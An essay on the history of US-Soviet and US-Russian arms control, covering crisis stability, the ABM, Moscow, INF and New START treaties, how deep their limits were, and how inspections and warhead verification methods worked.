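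His main worry was surprise attack. If each side could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first, two governments that wanted peace might still go to war, because each would fear that the other was about to strike. If enough weapons on both sides could survive an attack and retaliate, neither would gain by going first, a condition specialists call crisis stability.

The total number of warheads is a poor measure of crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads on missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would need 2,000 warheads to destroy all 1,000 silos, twice as many as it has. With ten warheads per missile, each side has only 100 silos, and an attacker could destroy them all with 200 warheads from 20 missiles and have 800 left. Halving both forces would not help, since 100 warheads could then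 destroy the remaining 50 silos. START II would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads.

By the same reasoning, a government should not mind if its rival puts missiles on submarines, which are hard to find and destroy. It should worry more about accurate missiles aimed at its own silos, and about defences that could protect the rival's cities from retaliation. Schelling compared the resulting standoff to an exchange of hostages. He argued that it did not depend on trust, because both sides shared an interest in removing the advantage of striking first.

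The theory has weaknesses. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991), points out that it is hard to find even one war that both sides would have preferred to call off immediately after it began. Most wars start because governments want incompatible things, and technical limits on missiles do not change that. The early theorists also rarely said outright that the United States would be safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy, which was an awkward claim for a country that had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first.

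Governments had other motives too. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three groups, those who wanted disarmament, those who wanted stability and those who wanted an advantage over the other side, and finds that successful agreements usually offered something to more than one of them. American leaders privately judged proposals by asking which country would gain from them.

The superpowers did not need low warhead totals to achieve stability or gain an advantage. A high ceiling also made cheating less dangerous, because 100 hidden warheads would double an arsenal of 100 but add less than 2 percent to one of 6,000.

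### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

Early agreements generally placed modest limits on nuclear forces. De Wolf, writing about American missile defence plans in the 1980s, calls the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 the major exception. The treaty (*Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territories against strategic missiles. Each could defend two areas, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with up to 100 interceptor missiles in each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one area. The Soviet Union chose Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field in North Dakota, whose defences Congress soon stopped funding.

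The treaty was also meant to prevent either side from preparing a larger system. It banned developing or testing defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, so that they could not easily guide interceptors over its interior.

These limits were very low compared with the opposing missile forces. American missiles carried about 4,000 warheads at the end of 1972, so 100 interceptors would have stopped only 2.5 percent of them even if none had missed.

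In a June 1972 briefing quoted by the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, explained to members of Congress how limiting defences would reduce the incentive to keep adding offensive weapons. If both countries built nationwide defences, each would need more missiles and warheads to get through the other's, which would then be a reason to build more defences.

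Limits on missile defences may have reduced the incentive to build warheads, but the number of warheads still rose. By 1979 American missiles carried 80 percent more warheads than in 1972, and Soviet missiles carried three times as many. Supporters of the limits can reply that both countries would have built even more if they had faced large defences, which is plausible but impossible to check. Kissinger did not see limits on defences this way at first. In May 1969 he told Nixon that a ban on missile defences was probably not in the American interest because it would make Soviet retaliation more effective. He also objected to a ban on multiple warheads, which would have directly restricted offensive weapons.

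The treaty's ceiling depended heavily on what Congress would fund. In March 1969 Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, proposed a system called Safeguard with twelve sites. The Senate split evenly on the first phase that August, and only the vice-president's casting vote got it through. As *The Purposes of Arms Control* recounts, Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not fund all twelve sites soon, and they began to favour a strict treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress would allow the United States. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and Moscow accepted the principle at once.

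Laird and Packard regretted the offer when the Senate seemed ready to fund more missile-defense sites. In 1971 the Pentagon asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, but Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. The Soviet government had already scaled back its plans for defending Moscow, according to a CIA report of August 1970. Both sides gave up options in 1972, but neither gave up a large system it was clearly about to build.

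The Pentagon also won concessions that later made the treaty easier to leave. Research remained legal even on the most advanced defences, as long as it stopped short of testing. The treaty had no expiry date, but either country could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". The Soviet delegation and the American supporters of a permanent limit thought this withdrawal clause unnecessary. Pentagon officials and Kissinger's staff insisted on it because they hoped to build larger defences once the technology and the politics had improved.

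In the 1980s the Reagan administration reinterpreted the treaty to allow work on space-based defences, and the Clinton administration restored the older reading. George W. Bush announced on 13 December 2001 that the United States would withdraw, saying that the treaty hindered the development of defences against terrorists and "rogue" states (Bush, 2001). The American notice, as the Arms Control Association quotes it, referred to states and other groups seeking long-range missiles and weapons of mass destruction. The Los Angeles Times (2001) noted that no government had scrapped a major arms control agreement before in the nuclear age.

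The US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty took effect on 13 June 2002. In his *Statement on Formal Withdrawal From the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (Bush, 2002), President Bush said the task was now to deploy defences against limited missile attacks. A few days later, builders broke ground on a site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited, according to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

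Russia reacted mildly. Putin (2001), in his *Response to the U.S. decision to withdraw from the ABM treaty*, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, because Russian missiles could penetrate defences. No rapid build-up followed, and the American stockpile fell sharply over the next five years. But this did little to test the treaty's logic, because the new defences stayed small. By 2017 the United States had 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed at one site. Russia has since developed delivery systems to evade missile defences, so the withdrawal may have affected the kinds of weapons it built more than their number.

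### What good compliance can show

Governments have obeyed most arms control treaties most of the time, and some scholars have concluded that treaties need little enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, argue that the conclusion does not follow. Their argument has five steps:

1. Compliance is high, and governments rarely punish violations.
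2. But governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to be broken repeatedly.
3. High compliance could therefore mean that governments keep difficult promises, or that they mostly make easy ones.
4. To tell which, researchers have to measure how far a treaty made its members depart from what they would have done without it.
5. The more a treaty demands, the more a member can usually gain by cheating, so demanding treaties need stronger penalties.

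They compare this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes. An orchestra that has cut its rehearsals may make no more mistakes than before because it has switched to easier music.

The measure in the fourth step is what they call the depth of cooperation. For a treaty that limits weapons, it can be written as:

depth = weapons a state would have had without the treaty − weapons the treaty allows

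If the result is zero or negative, the treaty requires no restraint. The first number is always a guess, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. Downs and colleagues suggest using either the level at the time of signing or a projection of the earlier trend, and admit that both are crude.

A model of two countries that each charge a 100 percent tariff illustrates the fifth step. Each would gain from a mutual reduction but would gain even more by cheating while the other complied. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent reduction. Even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a reduction of more than about 37 percent, because beyond that point the immediate gain from cheating outweighs all later losses. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions and do not apply to missiles, but the pattern does if cheating on an arms treaty has similar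 rewards.

The naval treaty that the main sea powers signed in Washington in 1922 fits the argument because it was unusually ambitious and had serious compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers were closer to 36,000 tons than the permitted 33,000, and the Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent larger than Japan had announced.

The SALT agreements fit the argument in a different way, because they required so little. SALT I mostly froze launchers at existing levels. SALT II would have required real cuts in launchers and bombers, but Downs and colleagues point out that it allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40 percent by 1985. If the cruise missiles permitted on bombers are included, the total number of nuclear weapons could have risen by 50 to 70 percent. The arms control scholar Jozef Goldblat found a "remarkable compatibility" between these limits and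 the weapons programmes both sides had already planned.

### The Moscow Treaty

The argument works best for the Moscow Treaty of May 2002. Its ceiling of 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads only repeated the range that Bush had announced six months earlier. Even allowing for different counting rules, that range looks like a cut of more than 60 percent from the roughly 6,000 warheads that the United States had declared under START I. In December 2001, the White House's *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001) predicted the lowest level of deployed strategic weapons in decades. The treaty's first article defined the reductions by referring to the two presidents' earlier statements.

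The treaty therefore required almost no cuts beyond those the United States already planned. Russia probably gave up little either, since it could not afford to replace all its ageing missiles. The treaty also had no inspection rules of its own, did not define which warheads counted and allowed either side to leave on three months' notice.

The Moscow Treaty's ceiling of 2,200 warheads never applied. The United States and Russia had until 31 December 2012 to meet it, the same day the treaty was due to expire. New START replaced the treaty in February 2011, almost two years before the deadline. Until then, either country could have exceeded the ceiling without breaking the treaty.

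The treaty may still have had some value, because it gave Russia a formal record of what the United States intended. Putin had wanted a signed agreement, while Bush would have been content with less. But the treaty recorded a decision its parties had already made, so even perfect compliance would have shown almost nothing about whether arms control works.

### Two deeper treaties

The INF Treaty is much harder to explain in this way. Both sides destroyed expensive missiles they had recently built, and the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many as the United States. NATO had planned to install 572 American missiles in western Europe and was still installing them in 1987. The treaty required a large change from both existing forces and published plans.

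START I also required large cuts, which Downs and colleagues put at about 30 percent of the missiles and bombers it covered and 40 percent of the warheads, though they note that the treaty counted fewer warheads than the two sides really had. But they doubt that either treaty was as deep as it looks, because the baseline is the forces and trends of a Soviet political system that no longer existed when they wrote. They say nobody would measure NATO's success by comparing Germany's behaviour during and after the Second World War.

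This objection is stronger for START I than for the INF Treaty. The two sides signed START I only five months before the Soviet Union dissolved, and even without the treaty Russia would have been too poor to keep the whole Soviet arsenal. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the Washington defence research institute CSBA, likewise describes caps and reductions as relatively easy to agree once the Soviet collapse had removed the old rivalry. But the Soviet Union signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 and had destroyed its INF missiles by the summer of 1991, before it dissolved. Its leadership had changed its policy, though the country could still have kept the missiles.

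Jervis attributes the progress of those years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union. If he is right, Gorbachev might have withdrawn some of the missiles without a treaty, but he would have had less reason to destroy all of them unless the United States committed to do the same. The INF Treaty therefore probably has the best claim to depth of any of the missile treaties. The United States left it in 2019, citing a Russian violation. Such a violation is roughly what Downs and colleagues would expect of a demanding treaty with weak penalties.

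### The price of ratification

An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so a determined minority can demand something in return. The armed forces also have influence, because senators are reluctant to support limits that military leaders oppose. In June 1972 Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that he could support the SALT agreements only if Congress also funded new weapons, mainly the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Trident missiles now carry about 1,000 warheads, well over half of deployed American strategic warheads.

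New START required larger concessions. To win Republican votes, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain warheads, and more than $100 billion for missiles, submarines and bombers. Jon Kyl, the Republican senator who had led the bargaining over the money, voted against the treaty, but the Senate approved it in December 2010 by 71 votes to 26.

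The programme has since grown. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits?* (2026) puts its cost at about $1 trillion over the next decade, for new submarines, land-based missiles, bombers and factories. The treaty is responsible for at most part of this, because the existing submarines and missiles were old and any administration would have had to replace or retire them. The treaty may also have saved some money by letting planners assume that Russia's deployed force would stay the same size. But while it removed a few hundred warheads from the American count, it also helped create broad political support for rebuilding the whole force, which does little for Schelling and Halperin's third aim of reducing the cost of preparing for war.

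Negotiations can add weapons even before anyone signs, because a government has more to trade if it has started a programme that its rival fears. Nixon and Kissinger used Safeguard as a bargaining chip. Early in 1971 two members of Kissinger's staff argued for continuing it, and they thought a bargain with Moscow mattered more than its protection against China. The United States traded away most of the system, but long-range cruise missiles were harder to trade. Kissinger supported them in the 1970s partly as a bargaining chip, but the armed forces came to want them, and SALT II permitted thousands.

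Bargaining chips also make depth harder to measure. When NATO decided in 1979 to install its 572 missiles, it also offered to negotiate over them. If NATO installed some of them mainly to trade for Soviet missiles, the INF Treaty removed weapons that the prospect of a treaty had helped to create.

### Ceilings that restrain later

A ceiling at or above existing forces can still prevent a build-up. This is the best defence of SALT I, which produces very different results under the two baselines that Downs and colleagues propose. Compared with Soviet forces in 1972, the limit on land-based missiles required no reduction. But the Soviet Union had been adding about 200 of these missiles a year since 1966. Five more years at that rate would have taken it from 1,547 to roughly 2,560, while the agreement allowed 1,618 silos. Compared with that projection, the agreement prevented more than 900 missiles.

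The second estimate is probably too generous. Moscow may have planned to stop once it had caught up with the United States, and it was about to start putting multiple warheads on its missiles, which reduced its need for more silos. But the first estimate is too harsh, because it assumes that a government building up rapidly would have stopped on the day it signed even without a treaty. The United States had not added a launcher since 1967, so the depth for the American side was zero on either baseline.

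The same argument applies to New START. According to some estimates cited by the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States could deploy another 1,900 warheads from storage within a decade, which would more than double its deployed force. The treaty's ceiling prohibited that increase, but for most of the treaty's life neither government seems to have wanted one, so the ceiling restricted them little. By 2026 the American position had changed. Austin Long, a former Pentagon official, advocates adding a modest number of warheads to existing missiles because China's growing force gives the United States more targets. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen submarine missile tubes that the United States had closed under New START.

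How much a treaty constrains its members can change after they sign it. The ABM Treaty constrained the United States little in 1972, when Congress was unwilling to pay for a large missile defence. By 2001 the government wanted to build one that the treaty prohibited, and it used the withdrawal clause that the Pentagon had insisted on. A ceiling well above present forces is easy to accept because neither side wants to exceed it yet, but it may not last, because neither side finds out whether the other will obey it until one of them does.

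Some specialists now think numerical limits were never the most useful part of these treaties. Albertson (2026) argues in *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* that a new US-Russian treaty should concentrate on inspections and information exchange instead of limits. Michael Elliott, who represented the American military leadership in the New START talks, told the Council on Foreign Relations that without inspections, intelligence estimates become less precise and cautious commanders ask for more weapons.

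## What inspectors could check

Satellites can count missile silos, which cannot move, and missile submarines, which have to come into port. Warheads are harder to count because they fit on a truck and can sit in an ordinary-looking bunker. Nobody can count them reliably without getting close, and governments have good reasons to keep foreigners away, including the need to keep warhead designs secret. Washington and Moscow therefore tended to limit what they could already see, beginning with a treaty on nuclear tests in 1963.

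### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion produces a tremor that may look like a small earthquake. Scientists from both sides had studied the problem in Geneva that summer. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), they concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could pick up explosions in the atmosphere as small as one kiloton. The network would also catch nine in ten underground explosions of at least five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

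Detecting a tremor does not show what caused it, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit some of the sites. For several years it usually asked for 20 visits a year, enough to check a fifth of the unexplained tremors on Soviet territory. The Harvard Crimson's March 1963 article *Towards a Test Ban* describes the United States reducing its request to ten and then to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five, according to Burr and Montford. Khrushchev usually offered three. He withdrew that offer in late 1961, then offered two or three again at the end of 1962.

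Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, says that Soviet diplomats believed after two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean that Washington would accept two to four inspections. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. No interpreter had been present. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept an offer that the Americans said Dean had never made.

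The gap between three and seven visits a year was technically small. If 20 visits would have covered a fifth of the unexplained tremors, there were about 100 a year. With sites chosen at random, the chance of visiting the site of a single secret test would have been 3 percent under the Soviet offer and 7 percent under the American one. For ten secret Soviet tests in a year, the chance of catching at least one would have been about 27 percent with three visits and 53 percent with seven. These figures are probably too low, because inspectors would have chosen the most suspicious tremors and seismology was improving. But they give little reason to think that seven visits would have been enough and three too few. An article in War on the Rocks, which applies the episode to AI verification, calls both numbers political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should accept.

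Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the Western scientists who favoured inspections were trying "to introduce spies into USSR". In his memoirs he gave a different reason for opposing inspections, that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion of spying had some basis. Burr and Montford find that the hope of opening up Soviet society through inspections strongly influenced American policy, and Eisenhower spoke in 1959 of opening it to "qualified observers". Kennedy was constrained by conservative senators, who had long insisted on an ironclad system, and by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who wanted to go on testing in any case.

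In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections. The negotiators then left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. They finished the talks in 12 days. The treaty ended atmospheric testing by the two superpowers, but both kept developing warheads by testing underground.

### Enough inspection, but not too much

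Khrushchev's problem is the subject of a mathematical model by Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. They ask why rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons when both would save money by doing so. The usual answer is that each fears secret cheating. But a government could remove that fear by letting the other side look, so Coe and Vaynman try to explain why it refuses. The model works like this:

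1. One country can try to build new weapons in secret, and a rival watches it. Each attempt costs money and may fail.
2. Without an agreement, the first country arms. The rival either tolerates this or responds with weapons, sanctions or war. An agreement would save both of them these costs.
3. Under an agreement, the rival offers better terms in return for restraint, and withdraws them if it detects cheating.
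4. The first country complies only if it expects to lose at least as much from being caught as it would gain from cheating. The chance of detection therefore has to reach a certain minimum.
5. If satellites and spies provide that minimum, the two countries can agree without inspectors. Otherwise the first country has to let inspectors in.
6. Inspectors may also learn how to attack the country or outbuild it. Beyond some level of openness, the rival does better by using this knowledge than by keeping the agreement.
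7. An agreement with inspectors is possible only if the minimum in step 4 is no higher than the maximum in step 6.

In slightly simplified notation, the condition in step 4 is:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλG

Here τ is the chance of detecting an attempt, λ is the chance that it succeeds, k is the cost of trying, G is the gain from having the new weapons, and S is what the two countries save by agreeing. The discount δ is there because later gains are worth less than immediate ones. The left side is what a cheater stands to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

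Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10 percent chance of success, success is worth 50, and the agreement saves 10. Ignoring the discount, the expected gain from cheating is 4 (a tenth of 50, minus 1). The expected loss is 1 + 9τ, where τ is the chance of detection, so τ must be at least one in three to deter cheating. If satellites provide only a 20 percent chance, the countries need inspectors. If inspections can raise the chance to 50 percent before the inspections themselves become dangerous, any arrangement that puts it between 33 and 50 percent will work. If inspections become dangerous at 25 percent, no agreement is possible, even though both countries would benefit from one.

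The model implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. Civilian reactors contain few military secrets, which helps explain why the safeguards on states without nuclear weapons were easier to accept. Coe and Vaynman also argue that holding a technically capable country to 100 weapons requires less monitoring than holding it to none, because a few hidden weapons would matter less. The superpowers' high limits reduced the need for intrusive inspection for the same reason.

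### How well the history fits

Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspections of presidential palaces and of its Special Security Office, which had hidden the programmes and also guarded Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had placed agents in inspection teams. The inspections that could have proved Iraq's compliance would also have shown how to reach him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

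Between the world wars, the main naval powers agreed, without providing for inspectors, to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. They did not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, because countries could quickly turn factories and civilians to military use. France wanted inspections. Britain refused them, partly because its stocks had run so low that it relied on other countries not knowing. The head of its navy called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Khrushchev later had the same worry that inspections would expose weakness.

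Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a 1964 proposal to freeze American and Soviet missile forces. In their online appendix, they explain that the freeze would have required inspectors, whom Moscow rejected. American officials also had private doubts, because Soviet inspectors might learn about US warheads. SALT I limited launchers because the two sides relied on satellites, which could show launchers but not the missiles inside.

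This explains well what SALT I counted, but it is weaker on why the talks succeeded. According to the appendix, the Soviet Union opposed the freeze partly because it was behind in numbers. By 1972 it had more land-based missiles than the United States. American satellites were already photographing Soviet missile sites in 1964, though with less detail and coverage than later ones. Satellites improved over the same years that the Soviet Union caught up in numbers, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes.

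Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That figure doesn't measure how much of the spending safer inspections could have prevented. Their evidence also depends on how officials judged the risks of inspection, and few internal Soviet records are available. Inferring that the risk was low because an agreement followed could be circular.

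### Watching a missile factory

The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first of the superpowers' missile treaties to rely on inspectors. The missiles it banned were carried on launchers that could move at night and escape satellites. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". Critics called this the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into a Kellogg's cereal plant. The Soviet Union refused. The Americans later realised that they did not want such inspections either, because Soviet inspectors could have asked to see factories working on stealth aircraft and radar, and the CIA recommended no inspections at all.

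The hardest case was a Soviet factory that made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it allowed. The two missiles had identical first stages and left the factory in closed canisters. Opening every canister would have shown the Americans how the permitted missile was built, so the United States developed an X-ray sensor for the factory exit that measured the second stage, where the two missiles differed. Inspectors could then tell whether a missile was banned but learned little else about it.

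The treaty allowed up to 30 American inspectors to live beside the factory, at Votkinsk in the Urals, for up to 13 years. Soviet inspectors had the same right at a missile plant in Utah. Teams from each country also visited missile bases and watched missiles being destroyed. The Soviet side later accused the Americans of taking X-ray images several centimetres larger than the agreed size.

Moscow came to accept inspections partly because of the sensor and partly because Soviet officials under Gorbachev reviewed their old objections and decided that they had exaggerated the danger. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986 the head of the armed forces, Akhromeyev, opposed inspections of troops in Europe because foreigners would "see all that shame", meaning badly organised Soviet divisions. The political leaders outvoted him. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, later wrote that resistance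 to inspections had mostly been an effort to hide "weaknesses and inadequacies".

Coe and Vaynman see this as evidence for their model, because both sides now judged the risk to be small. But Khrushchev had also wanted to hide weakness, which was one reason he kept inspectors out. Gorbachev's government accepted much of the embarrassment, partly because it no longer thought an American attack was likely. How dangerous an inspection seems depends on what a government expects its rival to do with the information, and a change of leadership can alter that judgment faster than any new sensor can.

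### Eighteen inspections a year

START I extended this system to strategic weapons, with monitors at missile plants and 28 short-notice inspections a year. New START reduced the number of inspections to 18. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains that each visit to an operating base could cover what had taken two inspections under START I, and that Russia had far fewer sites to inspect. New START also replaced permanent monitoring at factories with a requirement that each side notify the other within 48 hours of a missile leaving the plant.

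Twice a year, each country declared how many missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads it had and where it based them. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. Between declarations, each side notified the other of changes, such as a bomber leaving the country for more than 24 hours. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they exchanged 1,800 of these notifications in the treaty's first year, and that each carried out all 18 inspections it was allowed. They also had to share flight data from up to five missile tests a year.

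Inspectors then checked a sample. Ten of the 18 annual inspections were at bases with deployed weapons, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its re-entry vehicles. The hosts could cover the vehicles, but had to cover each one separately so that inspectors could still count them. The other eight inspections were at sites with only non-deployed weapons, such as spare missiles in storage.

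| Method | What it could show | What stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Silos, submarines in port, bombers at bases | Warheads inside missiles and bunkers |
| Declarations and notifications | Numbers, locations and movements as reported | Anything reported falsely, until an inspection |
| INF factory monitoring | Whether a missile leaving the plant was banned | Most of the design of permitted missiles |
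| New START inspection of a deployed missile | Number of re-entry vehicles on that missile | Their contents and design |
| New START inspection of non-deployed weapons | Spare missiles, launchers and bombers | Warheads in storage |

Checking one missile per visit could reveal large-scale cheating, even though the sample is small. Suppose a country with 500 deployed missiles secretly put two extra warheads on each of 75 missiles, or 150 in total. Inspectors who checked ten missiles a year at random would have about an 80 percent chance of finding an overloaded missile within a year and 96 percent within two. If the country hid only 20 warheads, on ten missiles, the chance would be 18 percent a year. These estimates assume that the short notice before inspections would keep crews from removing the extra warheads in time, as it was meant to. Edward Warner, who represented the Pentagon in the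 negotiations, told the Senate that each side would know the other had "a significant capability to uncover discrepancies", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Inspection Regime is the Key to New Start*.

The two governments stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed them. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023. The U.S. State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025) could not determine whether Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads, partly because Russia's last declaration had listed 1,549. NTI notes that the United States had still not detected Russia breaking out of the treaty's limits. So without inspectors, American intelligence could probably have noticed a large expansion but could not confirm the exact number of deployed warheads.

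### Checking a warhead without learning its design

New START counted every re-entry vehicle on a deployed missile as a warhead, so inspectors did not need to know whether an object under a cover was a real one. A country that used dummies would only waste part of its allowance. Under a treaty that required countries to destroy warheads, a government could gain by handing over a dummy and keeping the real warhead. Inspectors would need proof that the object was genuine, and the most direct proof, a look inside, would reveal its design.

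In July 1989 American and Soviet scientists tested radiation detectors on a real nuclear weapon. The Soviet government let the Natural Resources Defense Council bring one aboard the *Slava*, a cruiser in the Black Sea carrying a nuclear-armed cruise missile. From outside the launch tube, the detector picked up gamma rays characteristic of plutonium and uranium-235. A Soviet helicopter with neutron detectors also sensed the warhead from tens of metres away.

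The experiment showed that a detector can identify a lightly shielded warhead at close range. A detector would be much less useful for finding hidden warheads, because heavy shielding can block the radiation and inspectors would first need to know where to look. The detailed gamma-ray readings also reveal information about the materials inside a weapon. The Soviet government accepted that disclosure for one missile, but neither superpower was likely to accept it for its whole arsenal.

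From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on a way to hide those readings as part of the Trilateral Initiative, a plan to place surplus weapons material under IAEA inspection. The inspectors' equipment would measure a sealed container and check, for example, whether it held more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. An "information barrier" would keep the measurements inside the machine and show inspectors only a simple result, such as a green or red light.

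The information barrier protects the secret but makes the result harder to trust. Inspectors must be sure that the owner has not rigged the machine to show green, and the owner must be sure that the machine does not secretly record the data. Whichever side builds the machine or handles it last could tamper with it. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, say that when the initiative ended, the parties had not solved this problem or settled what would make disarmament irreversible. The parties had considered methods for plutonium but not for uranium. Mayhew and colleagues mostly blame a loss of political momentum.

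The United Kingdom and Norway worked on the procedures for dismantling a warhead from 2007 to 2015. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty prohibits Britain from helping it make them, so the exercises had to avoid revealing anything about a real design. In one exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear-armed state and Britons played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of weapons material. The two countries could practise using seals, escorting inspectors and giving them access to secret buildings, but they could not show that the method would work on a real warhead.

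In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that would not collect the secret. It borrows from cryptography, where a "zero-knowledge proof" lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It compares a warhead with one that the inspectors already accept as genuine, such as one they picked from a deployed missile.

A beam of neutrons passes through the warhead to a set of detectors that count them. Suppose the final count at each detector should be 1,000, and a genuine warhead would let 300 neutrons through to one of them. Before the test, the owner secretly loads that detector with a count of 700. If the warhead is genuine, every detector ends at 1,000, apart from random variation, so the inspectors never learn that 300 neutrons got through. If a dummy lets 450 through, the inspectors see a total of 1,150 instead.

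The owner could try to cheat by preparing one set of detectors for the genuine warhead and another for a dummy. To prevent this, the inspectors choose at random which set to use on each object. A cheating owner would then have a 50 percent chance of escaping detection in one test and about a 0.1 percent chance in ten tests.

In 2016 a Princeton team that included Glaser and Goldston reported that a version of the system it had built could tell apart arrangements of small steel and aluminium cubes without recording what they looked like. In 2018 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported tests of a related method that uses high-energy photons and is sensitive to particular isotopes. It distinguished uranium stand-ins for real warheads from fakes. Neither team used a real warhead, so the experiments support the physics but provide little evidence about how the methods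 would work inside a weapons plant.

### Technique or political will

In 1972, verification was a real obstacle to limiting all warheads. Satellites could not count them, the Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, and nobody had shown how to verify a warhead without exposing its design. By the 1990s, INF and START I inspections were routine, and experts had at least a plausible way to check weapons material. Since then, a lack of political will has been the larger obstacle.

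The test ban is the best evidence that arms treaties can falter for reasons other than weak verification methods. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, opened for signature in 1996, provides for a global network of seismic and other monitoring stations and a right to inspect suspicious sites. Much of the network already operates, but the treaty has never taken effect. New START inspections stopped because of a pandemic and then a political decision, not because the methods had failed. Weisiger (2024) argues in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* that before anyone can seriously plan how to enforce an agreement, they have to ask why adversaries would negotiate at all.

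The strongest argument on the other side is that none of the detectors or protocols can find an undeclared warhead in a bunker that inspectors do not know about. The IAEA did check South Africa's claim to have given up all its weapons, but South Africa had made only about half a dozen, and its government gave inspectors access "any time, anywhere". A superpower with thousands of warheads and working weapons plants would find such access much harder to accept.

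This matters most for deep disarmament, because the same number of hidden warheads matters more when the permitted stockpile is small. Washington and Moscow could therefore have accepted a high ceiling on their whole stockpiles with imperfect inspections, then improved the inspections as the numbers came down.

The development of verification methods also depends on political interest. In late 1983 the Pentagon first asked a weapons laboratory for ways to monitor factory exits, but serious design work began only in 1986, when an INF agreement looked more likely. If two governments had been as interested in verifying stored warheads, they might have tested the methods on real warheads by now. When the United States proposed a freeze on all warheads in 2020, Russia rejected conditions that included new verification measures, so the two sides never found out whether inspectors could have verified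 the freeze.

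## How the limits ended and who stayed outside them

Every agreement between Washington and Moscow that capped strategic forces had a fixed term, so the limits lapsed unless both governments acted to keep them. The treaties also let a country leave early after giving notice.

### Terms, notice and suspension

| Treaty | Term | Notice to withdraw | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 5 years | 6 months | Ran out, 1977 |
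| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | US withdrew, 2002 |
| INF Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months | US withdrew, 2019 |
| START I | 15 years, renewable | 6 months | Ran out, 2009 |
| Moscow Treaty (SORT) | To the end of 2012 | 3 months | New START replaced it, 2011 |
| New START | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Ran out, 2026 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 25 years, unlimited since 1995 | 3 months | In force |

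A member that leaves early usually has to declare that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests", a formula that dates from the test ban of 1963. The member decides for itself whether this has happened. The NPT also requires a departing member to describe the events to the other members and to the UN Security Council. The Moscow Treaty did not require a reason.

Almost any government can claim that its supreme interests are at stake, so the useful part of these withdrawal clauses is the notice period. It gives the other members a few months to negotiate or to prepare for the end of the limits.

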